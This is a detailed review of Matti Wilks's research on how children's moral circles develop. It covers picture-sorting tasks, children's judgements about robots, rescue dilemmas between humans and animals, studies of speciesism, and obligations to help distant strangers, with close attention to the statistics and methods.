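# Matti Wilks's research on how children's moral circles develop

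## What a moral circle is, and how children sort people, animals and things

Matti Wilks is a psychologist at the University of Edinburgh who studies the moral circle, the set of beings a person considers worthy of moral concern, with those who matter most at the centre. Having moral concern for a being means treating its welfare as mattering for its own sake. Wilks completed her doctorate at the University of Queensland in 2018 and then held postdoctoral posts at Princeton and Yale, according to her Edinburgh staff page, *Matti Wilks*. On her page at Edinburgh's Institute for Advanced Studies in the Humanities (IASH), *Dr Matti Wilks*, she describes a particular interest in "distant others", who include non-human animals, artificial entities, and people remote in space, culture or time.

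The image of the circle comes from the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that the boundary around those who deserve moral consideration has moved outwards over human history, from kin and tribe towards strangers and animals. *Moral expansiveness* (Crimston, Bain and colleagues, 2016) introduced a questionnaire for adults, the Moral Expansiveness Scale, which measures degrees of concern as well as who is inside or outside the boundary. Respondents place 30 entities in four zones. The inner circle, worth three points, is for those whose welfare the respondent feels obliged to ensure. The outer circle is worth two points, the fringes one, and everything beyond them zero. The total, from 0 to 90, reflects how many kinds of beings a person includes and how near the centre. In a sample of 117 American adults, the mean was 44.21. On average, respondents placed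 family and friends nearest the centre and villains farthest from it, beyond plants. Age had no detectable relationship with the total (r = −.09).

In *When development constricts our moral circle*, Marshall, Wilks and colleagues (2025) point to several domains in which younger children start out with a wider moral circle than older children and adults. This contrasts with a common view that the circle widens as children grow, from family and friends to distant others, which some scholars attribute to the growing power of reason.

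### Twenty-four pictures and three rings

Researchers at the University of Queensland, where Wilks was then a doctoral student, made the first attempt to map children's moral circles. In *The developmental origins of moral concern*, Neldner, Crimston and colleagues (2018) recruited 151 children aged 4 to 10 in the foyer of a science museum, with 19 to 25 children at each year of age. Each child sat beside a mat printed with three rings. The experimenter held up 24 pictures in random order, asked the child to name what each one showed, and then asked "how much do you care about" it. Things the child really cared about went in the inner ring, things they cared about a little bit in the middle ring, and things they did not care about at all in the outer ring.

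The pictures covered twelve categories. Some showed people: family and friends, members of the child's ingroup (the group a person belongs to) and of an outgroup (any other group), revered figures such as teachers and police officers, needy people such as the sick, and villains such as bullies. The others showed pets, food animals, animals with a high capacity to feel (high sentience), such as a dolphin, animals with low sentience, such as a beetle, plants, and objects such as plates and shoes. Before the first picture and again after every six, the experimenter checked that the child remembered what each ring meant, and only three children failed.

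Across all 24 pictures, the level of concern did not change with age (p = .768). The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized trend but could have missed a slight one. Girls expressed more concern than boys.

The distribution of that concern did change with age. Older children cared more than younger ones about sick children, people in wheelchairs and trees, and less about cats and plates. The other 19 pictures showed no significant trend. Among 24 separate tests, about one will reach the usual significance threshold by chance, and the result for plates (p = .040) is the most likely to have done so. The rise for sick children was the steepest of the five trends and the least likely to be due to chance.

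Neldner and colleagues also compared pairs of categories that they expected, from earlier research, to differ. The numbers below are coefficients from their statistical model, and a larger number means a wider gap.

| Comparison | Younger children | Older children |
|---|---|---|
| Humans (villains left out) against other life | Humans ahead (0.20) | Humans further ahead (0.57) |
| Pets against food animals | Pets ahead (1.75) | Pets ahead by less (1.00) |
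| Revered people against needy people | No reliable difference (revered ahead by 0.24) | No reliable difference (needy ahead by 0.40) |
| Family against ingroup | Family ahead (2.91) | Same gap |
| Ingroup against outgroup | Ingroup ahead (1.07) | Same gap |
| High-sentience against low-sentience animals | High-sentience ahead (1.20) | Same gap |
| Objects against villains | Objects ahead (1.98) | Same gap |

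Four of the seven gaps showed no sign of changing between the ages of 4 and 10. Children of these ages already put their ingroup above outgroups, and they care more about a shoe than about a bully. Adults who completed the Moral Expansiveness Scale also put their ingroup above outgroups and villains at the bottom, so these parts of the adult ordering seem to develop early.

The first row of the table matters most for the dispute over whether moral circles widen or narrow with age. Younger children put humans only slightly ahead of other life, and the lead grew with age. When the study appeared, its researchers stressed widening, and Crimston described a child's moral circle as becoming more inclusive with age in the University of Queensland's *Caring for the sick and casting out villains* (2018). Neldner and Wilks later stressed narrowing. In *How Do Children Value Animals?* (2022), they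 hold that children grant animals a high moral standing early on and that this standing falls from late childhood into adulthood.

The same press release opened by reporting that a chicken matters more than a sick person to a four-year-old, and added that four-year-olds rated sick people level with shoes. Mothers came first at every age. The study included only 19 four-year-olds, so a few different placements would have reordered the middle of their list. The trend across all 151 children is much firmer evidence that concern for sick people grows with age.

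### How a steady average can hide a change

The flat overall trend hides a difference in how the children used the rings. Suppose the inner ring scores 3, the middle ring 2 and the outer ring 1. A child who puts twelve pictures in the inner ring and twelve in the outer ring averages 2. So does a child who puts all 24 in the middle ring, even though only the first child has shut any pictures out.

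In the museum, younger children more often chose the extremes, caring a lot or not at all, while older children used the middle ring more. When Neldner and colleagues noticed this, they ran a second analysis that merged "a lot" and "a little" and asked only whether a child cared at all. Age now had a clear effect (p < .001). Each additional year of age raised the odds that a child would care at least a little about a given picture by roughly a quarter.

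Moral expansiveness stayed level by one measure and grew by another. The researchers suggested that children learn from the culture around them to include more beings than they otherwise would. They also suggested that people may have a "compassion quota", a limited amount of concern, so that including more beings leaves less for each. Both ideas fit the data, but the researchers tested neither.

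Alternatively, young children may simply favour the ends of a three-point scale, whatever it measures, which would produce the same pattern without any difference in moral outlook. The researchers also chose the second analysis after looking at the results, so it is weaker support than a test planned in advance. I put more weight on the changes for particular beings, since a general habit of choosing extremes can't easily explain why ratings for sick children rose while those for cats fell.

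### Six stickers

Children may say they care about others without acting on it, so the researchers added a small test of behaviour. After the sorting game, each child received six stickers as a reward. The experimenter explained that some children coming later might not get any, and that the child could put stickers in a donation box for them or keep them in an envelope. The experimenter then covered her eyes.

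Older children gave away more stickers, and the link with age was fairly strong (r = .45). Neldner and colleagues had predicted that children with larger moral circles would also give more, but once they took age into account, a child's average concern across all the pictures did not predict donations (r = .09, p = .287). Concern for humans other than villains did (r = .17, p = .042), accounting for about 3% of the variation in giving. Concern for other forms of life did not predict donations.

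A link between concern for people and giving is plausible, because the stickers were going to other children. But this was one of several correlations the researchers tested, and it only just reached statistical significance. Concern for needy people specifically did not predict giving, although the recipients were children who might go without. Girls expressed more concern than boys but gave slightly fewer stickers, though that difference could be due to chance. The sticker results show that generosity rises with age in this setting, but they give only weak support to the idea that the rings measure something that guides behaviour.

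### Does "care" mean moral concern?

The adult scale defines its terms using obligation and responsibility, which a four-year-old would not understand, so the children's version used the word "care", which parents already use when they tell children to look after a pet or a younger sibling. Neldner and colleagues acknowledged that younger children in particular might have sorted the pictures by how much they liked what was shown, or how well they knew it. If so, the fall in concern for cats might only mean that older children like cats less.

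*I May Not Like You, but I Still Care* (Neldner, Wilks and colleagues, 2022; in print 2023), a follow-up study, tested whether children treat "care" as another word for "like". The researchers gave the ring task to 281 Australian children, using 24 pictures and ages 4 to 10 as in the earlier study. The children sorted the pictures by how much they cared about the entities, liked them or knew about them. They distinguished caring from both liking and knowing, and the caring results reproduced the earlier study's main patterns, including the stable preferences and the changes with age.

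That answers the simplest objection, but it does not quite establish that caring is moral concern, because some kinds of caring are neither liking nor a judgement about whose welfare matters. A child may put a parent in the inner ring out of attachment, for instance. Discussing the ring task in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) similarly point out that a person might dislike people and love animals, yet still feel uncomfortable about saving an animal instead of a human. They add that sorting pictures one by one lets a child give everything a high rating, which is partly why they turned to rescue dilemmas, in which saving one party means losing another.

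Families at the museum were mostly white and middle class, and the researchers doubted that children in medieval Europe or in a present-day hunter-gatherer society would follow the same path. The follow-up agreed with the first study, but it also drew on mostly middle-class Australian children, so it doesn't show that the finding holds in other cultures.

### Robots

Robots are hard to place in a moral circle because they can move and talk like living things without being alive. *Children's perceptions of the moral worth of live agents* (Sommer, Nielsen and colleagues, 2019) examined where children place them. Wilks was the last author, and most of the team worked at the University of Queensland. According to *When it is ok to give the Robot Less* (Ayalon, Hok and colleagues, 2023), the researchers "harmed" various entities by placing a box over them and recorded how children aged 4 to 10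 responded. The children thought robots deserved some moral treatment, less than living things but more than objects. With age, they became more accepting of harm to objects and animal-like robots, but their judgements about living things and humanoid robots stayed constant.

The entities included a dog and a child. Wilks, Caviola and colleagues report that children thought it equally wrong to physically harm either one, but worse to give away the child than the dog. Since people give away dogs but not children, the judgement about giving them away may reflect custom as much as moral standing. The finding on physical harm was surprising enough that Wilks used it to predict that children would favour humans over animals less than adults do.

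Wilks studied robots again in *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots* (Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom, 2025), which reports four experiments. The first involved 116 children aged 4 to 13. Each child heard about a boy who pushed someone named Drew to the ground and called Drew a mean name. For some children Drew was another boy, and for others a robot or a toy bear. The children then rated, from 0 to 3, how much each act hurt Drew and how much Drew could think and feel. In a second experiment, 156 American adults answered the same questions.

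| Average rating (0 to 3) | Boy | Robot | Toy bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacity, such as memory and planning: children | 2.26 | 2.19 | 0.90 |
| Cognitive capacity: adults | 2.49 | 1.79 | 0.35 |
| Ability to feel, such as fear and hunger: children | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Ability to feel: adults | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| How much the act hurt Drew: children | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| How much the act hurt Drew: adults | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

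Adults thought the robot had a fair amount of cognitive capacity but almost no feeling, and that it suffered no more than the bear. Children thought the robot could be hurt nearly as much as a boy, and that whoever attacked it deserved about as much punishment as someone who attacked a boy.

To find out when the change begins, researchers in the third experiment asked 148 children aged 5 to 10 whether it was okay to treat Drew this way. This question comes closer to measuring whether children think Drew matters morally than whether they think Drew can be hurt. Older children were more inclined than younger ones to excuse mistreatment of the robot relative to the boy. They were also less likely to believe that the robot could feel, and beliefs about feeling predicted the moral answers better than beliefs about cognitive capacity did. In the fourth experiment, researchers gave 151 children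 four tokens to keep or share with a boy, a robot, a toy bear and a rock. Older children gave less to the robot relative to the boy, but the trend barely reached significance (p < .047).

Some children gave tokens to the rock, and in the first experiment the toy bear had scored above 2 out of 3 for being hurt, which makes all of these results harder to interpret. Reinecke and colleagues concede that younger children may have been playing along with a story. If young children pretend more readily than older ones, part of the apparent decline in concern for robots is due to older children pretending less. Children also shared their tokens in front of the experimenter, which may have made them more generous to everything.

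In the earlier study, Sommer and colleagues found that judgements about humanoid robots stayed steady between ages 4 and 10, but in the later experiments older children gave a humanoid robot lower standing than younger children did. The two results may be compatible, because the later decline was small and the methods differed considerably. The earlier study involved placing a box over a robot, while the later experiments involved a shove and an insult.

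Research by other groups tends to suggest that children's moral concern for robots declines with age. Ayalon and colleagues told 4- to 9-year-olds about a child who received more than another recipient. The children thought this less unfair when the other recipient was a robot rather than a child, and in the second of two experiments this difference was larger among older children. Flanagan, a researcher at Duke University, asked children about Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Children of all ages thought it wrong to hit or yell at either, though older children thought it slightly more acceptable.

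*Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?* (2026) comes closer than any of these experiments to making a child choose between a robot's safety and a human's. Its participants were preschoolers, whose choices generally favoured humans. They rated saving a badly behaved human as more appropriate than saving a badly behaved robot, but their ratings did not differ when both had behaved well.

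## Choosing whom to save: humans against animals

Unlike the ring task, a rescue dilemma makes a child choose, in this case between two sinking boats when there is time to save only one. Changing the numbers on each boat also shows roughly how much more someone values a person than a dog. Someone who saves one person rather than one dog may value the person only slightly more and might choose differently if there were two dogs, while someone who saves one person rather than 100 dogs evidently values the person much more.

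However, these choices show only relative priority. An adult who lets 100 dogs drown to save a stranger may still care a lot about dogs. If people favour humans more as they grow up, they may have come to care less about animals or more about strangers, and their choices alone don't show which.

### The two boats

In 2021 Wilks and Caviola, together with Guy Kahane and Paul Bloom, published what they believed was the first direct comparison of how children and adults make such choices. They recruited 622 participants, the number given in the abstract, and analyzed data from 554 after exclusions: 207 children aged 5 to 9 and 222 adults in the first study, and 61 children and 64 adults in the second.

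An experimenter told each child that two boats were sinking, that nobody on board could swim, and that the child could save only one boat. Children could also answer "can't decide". They practised by choosing between one bike and ten pens, then answered seven dilemmas about dogs and seven about pigs. Each set compared one person with 1, 2, 10 or 100 animals, and one animal with 2, 10 or 100 people. Adults answered the same questions online.

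Young children might simply pick the boat with more on it, so the researchers added control questions asking them to choose between one person and ten plates, and between one person and ten worms. They excluded 28 children who failed both. A child could sincerely want to save the worms, but it is hard to argue the same about the plates. The main results also held among the 169 children who passed both checks. A preference for larger numbers also can't explain choices between one person and one animal, where the age gap was already wide.

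| Dilemma | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| One person or one dog | 35% person, 28% dog | 85% person, 8% dog |
| One person or one pig | 57% person, 18% pig | 93% person, 3% pig |
| One person or 100 dogs | 71% saved the dogs | 61% saved the person |

When asked to choose between saving one person and one dog, 37% of children and 7% of adults were undecided, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Children Are More Likely to Prioritize the Needs of Animals*. Among those who did choose, about 56% of children and 91% of adults saved the person, a smaller gap between children and adults than when undecided participants are included.

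### How the bias score works

To combine the seven answers about each animal, the researchers gave each dilemma a weight of log₂(2x), where x is the size of the larger group. The weight is 1 for one against one, 2 when the larger group has two members, 4.32 for ten and 7.64 for 100. The logarithm makes the 100-animal dilemma count for more than the ten-animal dilemma, but not ten times more.

Saving people when they do not outnumber the animals adds the weight to the score, and saving animals when they do not outnumber the people subtracts it. Saving the larger group scores zero. The 2021 paper does not state this last rule, but it fits the published range of −14.96 to 14.96, since 1 + 2 + 4.32 + 7.64 = 14.96. The scoring key from a later Polish replication, which used the same system, confirms the rule and gives "can't decide" a score midway between those of the two choices.

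Here is how an imagined child would score:

| Dilemma | The child's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person or 1 dog | Person | 1 |
| 1 person or 2 dogs | Person | 2 |
| 1 person or 10 dogs | Can't decide | 2.16 |
| 1 person or 100 dogs | Dogs | 0 |
| 1 dog or 2 people | People | 0 |
| 1 dog or 10 people | People | 0 |
| 1 dog or 100 people | People | 0 |
| Total | | 5.16 |

This child seems to think one person is worth roughly ten dogs. The children actually tested averaged 0.24 for dogs, which is not significantly different from zero, while the adults averaged 9.89. For pigs, the children averaged 4.58 and the adults 12.3.

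Several patterns of answers can produce an average near zero, so the average of 0.24 doesn't establish that children value dogs and people equally. A child scores zero by answering "can't decide" every time, or by being undecided between one person and one dog and otherwise saving the larger group. A group would also average zero if half the children consistently saved dogs and half consistently saved people. The scores had a standard deviation of 6.66, so the children disagreed a good deal, and the average describes the group better than it describes a typical child.

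Wilks and Caviola's abstract is wrong about dogs when it says that "almost all adults" chose one human over even 100 dogs or pigs, since 61% chose the human over 100 dogs. Young (2021) noted in *Children are much less likely than adults to prioritise human over animal* that nearly 40% did not save the human. The researchers charted the adults' answers about 100 pigs without printing the percentage, but the scores allow a rough estimate. The adults' average for pigs fell 2.66 points short of the maximum, about half of the 5.07-point shortfall for dogs. If the shortfalls arose in similar ways, roughly four in five adults saved the person over 100 pigs, which makes "almost all" a generous description.

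### Mr. X, dog owners and age

Children who choose to save a dog may be saying what they would like to do, not what they think is right. In the second study, the researchers therefore introduced Mr. X, a character who always does the right thing, and asked which boat he would save. The children, this time aged 7 to 9, averaged 1.74 for dogs and 5.15 for pigs, while the adults averaged 10.66 and 12.02. Children favoured humans slightly more than in the first study, but the difference was small and could be due to chance. Some children may have been guessing what adults consider right, which would tend to make their answers more like the adults', but the gap between children and adults remained large.

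In the first study, the 45% of children who had regular contact with dogs leaned towards saving dogs over humans (an average score of −2.26), while the other children leaned towards saving humans (2.40). The children with regular dog contact also favoured humans over pigs less strongly than the others did (3.02 against 5.95). In the smaller second study, the difference for dogs was in the same direction but not statistically significant (p = .07), and the difference for pigs disappeared.

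Families that keep dogs may differ from other families in other ways, so these results do not show that living with a dog changes a child's priorities. Contact with dogs also cannot explain why adults favour humans more than children do. More adults than children had regular contact with dogs (69% in the first study), which should have lowered the adult average. Among people without such contact, adults averaged 11.83 and children 2.40.

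Wilks and Caviola had predicted that children would favour humans more as they got older, as the picture-sorting results had suggested. They found no reliable trend between ages 5 and 9 for dogs (r = .12, p = .07) or pigs (r = .04, p = .59), though they could have missed a weak rise for dogs. Most of the change seems to come after age 9, but they tested nobody between 10 and 17, so its timing is unknown. Some of the difference between children and adults may also be generational, since older adults favoured humans over dogs more than younger adults did.

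### Species or intelligence?

Someone who always saves the human may be showing speciesism, giving a being more or less moral weight merely because of its species. Or they may value cognitive capacities, such as reasoning, speech and planning. Humans usually have more of these capacities than other animals, so a choice between a person and a dog can't separate the two motives.

Like the adults, children in the first study rated people as smarter and more able to feel than dogs, and dogs as smarter and more able to feel than pigs. The gaps were about the same size in both age groups, so the children did not overrate the animals. They might still care less about those gaps than adults do.

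In Kinship's *Why Do Children Prefer to Save Dogs Over People?*, an article for pet owners, the psychologist Hal Herzog accepts that socialisation plays a part but thinks adults also reason more carefully about hard cases. Reasoning can lead people to favour humans. Tom Regan, a philosopher of animal rights, would have thrown a million dogs out of a lifeboat to save four people, because he thought death harmed a dog far less than a person. Herzog also cites an experiment in which adults told to rely on reason favoured a human over a very bright chimpanzee more than adults told to rely on emotion. Wilks replied that there is a coherent case for putting human lives first in many situations, but that the degree to which people do so is harder to defend.

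Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Speciesist*, used a story to separate species from cognitive capacity. In the story, a magical snowfall made some people and monkeys much smarter and others much less smart, and their descendants inherited the change. The smart people and smart monkeys could speak, solve difficult puzzles and plan for the future equally well. The less smart people and monkeys could do none of these things. All of them could feel pain and emotion equally, and all could survive on their own. The participants were 122 Americans (58 children and 64 adults) and 185 Spaniards (94 children and 91 adults), and the children were 6 to 10 years old. The researchers checked that the participants had understood the story, then asked them about the sinking boats.

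The researchers wanted to test three explanations of why children favour humans less than adults do:

- Children may place less weight on species. In that case they should favour the person less than adults do even when the monkey is equally smart. The researchers called this "late speciesism".
- Children may be just as speciesist as adults but care less about intelligence. They should then answer as adults do whenever the person and the monkey are equally smart.
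- Children may favour less capable beings, perhaps because such beings seem vulnerable. Making the monkey smarter should then make children less keen to save it.

In the table below, −1 means everyone saved the individual named first, and 1 means everyone saved the individual named second. "Can't decide" counts as 0. The effect size d is the gap between children and adults in standard deviations.

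| Choice | US adults | US children | d | Spanish adults | Spanish children | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart person or smart monkey | −0.62 | −0.14 | 0.74 | −0.60 | −0.18 | 0.55 |
| Less smart person or less smart monkey | −0.58 | 0.03 | 0.84 | −0.56 | −0.22 | 0.43 |
| Smart person or less smart monkey | −0.77 | 0.12 | 1.22 | −0.71 | −0.27 | 0.60 |
| Less smart person or smart monkey | −0.16 | 0.05 | 0.23 | −0.16 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
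| Smart person or "super smart" monkey | −0.20 | 0.41 | 0.74 | −0.09 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Smart person or less smart person | −0.50 | 0.00 | 0.66 | −0.37 | −0.31 | 0.08 |
| Smart monkey or less smart monkey | −0.52 | −0.19 | 0.43 | −0.48 | −0.34 | 0.18 |

The top two rows test speciesism directly because intelligence is equal. Adults in both countries clearly favoured the person, while children did so much less or not at all. This counts against the idea that children are as speciesist as adults and only care less about intelligence. American children may differ from adults in both speciesism and concern for intelligence, because they also showed no reliable preference for the smarter of two people or two monkeys.

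The results fit the vulnerability explanation less well. When the alternative was a smart person, American children were a little more willing to save the less smart monkey than the smart one, but this difference could be due to chance, and Spanish children were slightly more willing to save the smart one. Children in both countries favoured the "super smart" monkey, which was cleverer than any human.

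The story matched people and monkeys on thinking, feeling and self-reliance, but not on all their other differences. An adult might save the less smart person because people live longer or because the person's family would grieve. The researchers would count that answer as speciesist, although it does not rest on species alone. Caviola and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for lifespan, wellbeing or similarity to humans, among other things.

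The participants also filled in a questionnaire, the Speciesism Scale, with statements such as "Morally, animals always count for less than humans." The results do not support the claim that children are less speciesist than adults, which rests on the children's rescue choices. American children and adults scored about the same (16.59 and 15.95, with a maximum of 42), and Spanish children scored higher than Spanish adults (15.64 against 12.98). Adults' scores predicted whom they saved, but children's did not. Perhaps children struggle with such abstract statements.

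### Are the children just being even-handed?

Caviola and colleagues note that an average near zero could also come from children who dislike choosing or who try to be fair to both sides.

Indecision is the easier explanation to check because the answers are scored −1, 0 or 1, so the share of people who picked a side is roughly the square of the standard deviation plus the square of the mean. In the choice between the smart person and the smart monkey, about 90% of Spanish children picked a side (0.93² + 0.18²), compared with about two thirds of Spanish adults. The Spanish children were more decisive than the adults but disagreed with one another. Among the Americans, about 60% of children and 70% of adults picked a side, so indecision may have contributed more.

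Children could also pick a side each time but divide their rescues evenly overall. This should pull their averages toward zero in every dilemma, including those about two people or two monkeys. But Spanish children preferred the smarter person almost as strongly as adults did (−0.31 against −0.37), while caring much less about species. The American results alone do not rule out this explanation, because American children averaged exactly 0.00 on the same choice, as they would if they were dividing their rescues evenly.

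The results for the "super smart" monkey are further evidence against it, since the averages of 0.41 and 0.45 are well away from zero. American children always saw this dilemma last, so they might have chosen the monkey to balance their earlier choices, but they had not favoured people in the earlier dilemmas. They may have liked the monkey because it was extraordinary, but that would still be a preference.

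The Spanish participants also chose between saving one individual and saving five, and these results fit the late-speciesism account less well. Children and adults did not differ reliably in any of the four dilemmas that set one person against five monkeys, although the children leaned further towards the monkeys each time. Adults clearly preferred saving five less smart people to saving one smart person (0.53), but children did not (0.17). Adults may therefore have favoured both humans and larger groups more than children did, and the two preferences may have cancelled out when the larger group was monkeys. Nobody has tested that explanation. It is also hard to reconcile with the 2021 study, in which 61% of adults chose to save one person over 100 dogs, while the Spanish adults were almost evenly split between one smart person and five less smart monkeys (−0.15).

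### The Polish replication

Wilks and Caviola also repeated the comparison with a team in Poland, using a runaway train instead of the boats. The team showed 170 children aged 6 to 9 a track that forked towards LEGO people on one side and LEGO dogs or chimpanzees on the other, and asked which way the train should go. Separately, 178 Polish adults saw photographs of the figures online. The largest groups of figures had 50 members, which lowers the maximum bias score to 13.96.

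| | Polish children | Polish adults |
|---|---|---|
| Saved one person over one dog | 58% | 83% |
| Saved one person over one chimpanzee | 72% | 89% |
| Average bias score, dogs | 2.18 | 7.34 |
| Average bias score, chimpanzees | 4.38 | 8.01 |

Indecision can't explain why Polish children favoured humans less, because only one child said "can't decide" and the team excluded that child. The adults in this comparison did not have that option, but a second group who did showed the same pattern. As in the United States, the children's choices did not change reliably with age.

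Unlike the American children, Polish children also clearly favoured people over dogs, and the gap between children and adults was only a little over half as large as in the first American study. Contact with animals did not predict the Polish children's choices, which makes the American finding about dog owners look less general. It is risky to attribute any of these differences to culture, because the methods also differed. Choosing where to send a train means deciding whom to harm, which may feel different from choosing whom to rescue.

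The team also asked who should get a snack that a person, a dog and a chimpanzee all loved. Most children (71%) and adults (61%) chose the dog, while 16% of children and 29% of adults chose the person. People often give dogs treats, so these choices are weaker evidence about moral concern than the choices about the train.

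## Who must help whom: strangers, distance and group membership

A person can care little about a stranger and still think that any passer-by must save the stranger from drowning. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), Peter Singer wrote that someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, because muddy clothes matter far less than a death. He argued that the same principle holds whether the person in need is ten yards or ten thousand miles away, which would give people in rich countries heavy duties towards the distant poor.

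Looking back, Singer (2004) wrote in *Outsiders* that, as far as he knew, nobody had disputed the claim about distance in itself. He accepted that distance can make it less certain that help will reach the right person and do any good. Whether people believe that distance weakens the duty is a separate, psychological question. Baron and Miller (2000) asked American and Indian students about donating bone marrow, and both groups felt less responsibility towards a stranger across the world than towards one in the same town. The participants were adults, so the study doesn't show whether people hold this view from early childhood or acquire it later.

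### A walk or a flight away

In the two studies of *Does Distance Matter?*, Marshall and Wilks (2024) put the question to 207 American children aged 5 to 9 and 194 American adults. Experimenters interviewed the children over Zoom, and the adults answered the same questions in an online survey.

Each participant considered four pairs of people who did not know each other. Some pairs lived within walking distance of each other, and others lived an airplane trip apart. In Study 1, some pairs ate the same food, listened to the same music and played the same games, while others differed in all three. In Study 2, the experimenters also sorted the characters into two invented groups, the Prembalts and the Strizzers, who wore different coloured shirts.

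For each pair, participants answered yes or no to whether one person would "have to" help if the other needed help and the first could give it. The experimenter had explained that people can help by donating money, so that a long distance would not make help seem impossible. Marshall and Wilks left the need vague so that opinions about particular kinds of help would not influence the answers.

They divided the children at the median age, about seven years and eight months. The table gives the estimated probability of a "yes".

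| | Younger children | Older children | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, all pairs | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Study 2, all pairs | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Both studies, people living near each other | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Both studies, people living far apart | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Younger children were much more inclined than adults to say that a stranger has to help. Older children fell in between in both studies, though in Study 1 their difference from adults could be due to chance.

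The figures are estimates from a statistical model, not raw percentages of the answers, and they can change a good deal with the choice of model. For younger children judging similar strangers in Study 1, one model gives 0.40 and another, which covers only younger children, gives 0.74. Comparisons within a single model are therefore more reliable than any one figure.

### How much distance matters at each age

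Marshall and Wilks report the effect of distance as odds ratios. The odds of a "yes" are the chance of a "yes" divided by the chance of a "no". For younger children, the odds were 0.64 divided by 0.36, or about 1.78, when the people lived near each other, and 0.50 divided by 0.50, or 1, when they lived far apart. Dividing 1 by 1.78 gives the reported odds ratio of 0.56, so distance cut the younger children's odds of saying "yes" by about 44%.

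Among older children, distance cut the odds by about 85%. The researchers divided the older children's odds ratio by the younger children's and got 0.27. A value of 1 would mean that distance had the same proportional effect at both ages. The 95% credible interval, which under the model has a 95% chance of containing the true value, runs from 0.12 to 0.61, so the age difference is fairly clear. In one sentence of the Study 2 discussion, the researchers mistakenly describe younger children as more sensitive to distance than older ones, but the estimates in both studies show the opposite.

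The younger children took some account of distance. The interval for their own ratio runs from 0.33 to 0.97, which only just excludes 1. Marshall and Wilks therefore slightly overstate the finding when they write that young children think people must help others regardless of distance.

Younger children are harder to compare with adults, because adults almost always said "no". Distance lowered the probability of a "yes" by 14 percentage points for younger children and only 6 for adults, but it lowered the adults' odds by a larger proportion. Which group looks more sensitive to distance therefore depends on whether we compare probabilities or odds. In the combined data, older children were more sensitive than younger children on both measures, and their probability of a "yes" fell by 23 points. But most of that difference comes from Study 2. In Study 1 the probability fell by about the same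 amount at both ages, 15 points for younger children and 13 for older ones.

### Prembalts and Strizzers

In Study 1, similarity made no reliable difference to the children's answers. Younger children gave 0.40 for similar strangers and 0.34 for different ones. Adults distinguished between the two, although they rarely thought that anyone had to help (0.05 against 0.01).

Marshall and Wilks expected that naming the groups in Study 2 would make older children consider social distance, and that younger children would still disregard it. But the younger children clearly favoured the ingroup, with an estimate of 0.67 when both people belonged to the same group and 0.43 when they did not. The odds ratio was 0.38 (interval 0.19 to 0.75), so this effect is better established than the effect of distance on the same children.

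Study 2 gives no good evidence that favouring the ingroup grows or fades with age. Across all ages, the estimate was 0.32 for the ingroup and 0.13 for the outgroup, and older children did not differ reliably from younger children or adults in how much group membership affected their answers. The researchers nonetheless write that older children did not consider group membership.

These answers show that young children don't think everyone has the same duty to help everyone else. The younger children expected more help within a group than across groups. But even their estimate for helping an outgroup member (0.43) was higher than the older children's overall estimate (0.30) and far higher than the adults' (0.10).

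The children were not Prembalts or Strizzers, so they had no side to favour, unlike children ranking their own ingroup in the sorting task. They seem to have believed that belonging to a group creates duties to its other members. Other research suggests that this belief starts early. Marshall and Wilks cite an experiment in which 17-month-olds expected people who shared an invented identity to help one another more than people who did not. They also cite studies in which children thought that people owed more help to their ingroup, whether the groups were invented or real, such as those based on race and gender.

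Young children apply similar reasoning to harm. PsyPost's *According to kids, the moral obligation against harm doesn't apply equally* describes a study about two invented groups, the Zazes and the Flurps. When teasing was against the rules, children thought it was bad whoever the victim was. When told it was allowed, they still thought it was bad for a Zaz to tease another Zaz, but less bad for a Zaz to tease a Flurp. In effect, they treated harm within a group as wrong in itself, but their judgment of harm between groups depended partly on the rules.

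It is unclear which part of the Study 2 description affected children's answers. People in the same group shared a name, shirt colour, food, music and games. A comparison of the two studies suggests that the extra information changed younger children's answers, but the researchers chose that comparison after seeing the results and advise caution.

### Broken legs and the freedom to say no

In Study 2 the experimenters also asked "Why do you think that?" after each answer. Of the 211 classified reasons for saying "yes", 63 concerned feelings, need or the seriousness of the situation. These reasons came mainly from younger children, one of whom suggested that the person might have broken her leg. Another 31 appealed to kindness.

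Of the 199 reasons for saying "no", 91 were that people don't have to help. One child said everybody is "free to say no". Older children gave this reason most often, but it was also the most common reason among younger children who said "no". Marshall and Wilks connect it with the individualism of North American culture.

Children mentioned distance equally often when saying "yes" and "no" (35 times each). Some thought that living far apart removed the duty to help, while others said distance didn't matter because one could take an airplane. Children mentioned group membership more often when saying "yes" (41 times) than "no" (25 times), sometimes to say that people in different groups can still help each other.

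The story never explained why anyone needed help, so the child made up the broken leg. If younger children tend to imagine an emergency and older children a minor inconvenience, some of the age difference comes from the situations they imagine rather than from how widely they think duties extend. Adults, too, are more likely to think that people must help strangers when the need is urgent, so their low scores do not mean that they would excuse someone who walked past the drowning child in Singer's pond. Marshall and Wilks recognise the problem and recommend controlling the seriousness of the need in future research.

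### Do the answers measure a sense of duty?

Marshall and Wilks argue that the younger children were not just saying "yes" to almost any question an adult asked, because in earlier research young children readily said "no" to similar questions, for instance about a stranger who did not know that anyone needed help. The younger children's answers in Study 2 also varied with group membership, which reflexive agreement can't explain. But a milder tendency to agree could still have raised all of their answers, so it could more easily explain the age difference in the overall level of answers than the age difference in how children treated distance.

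The words "have to" might also mean something weaker to a six-year-old. In an earlier study, four-year-olds could distinguish what someone has to do from what that person likes to do or usually does. Yet when Marshall and Wilks also asked whether the person *will* help, the answers changed with age in much the same way. Young children may expect people to help as well as think they have to. Marshall and Wilks point to previous work in which children's predictions did not account for their obligation judgements, but that work used different scenarios.

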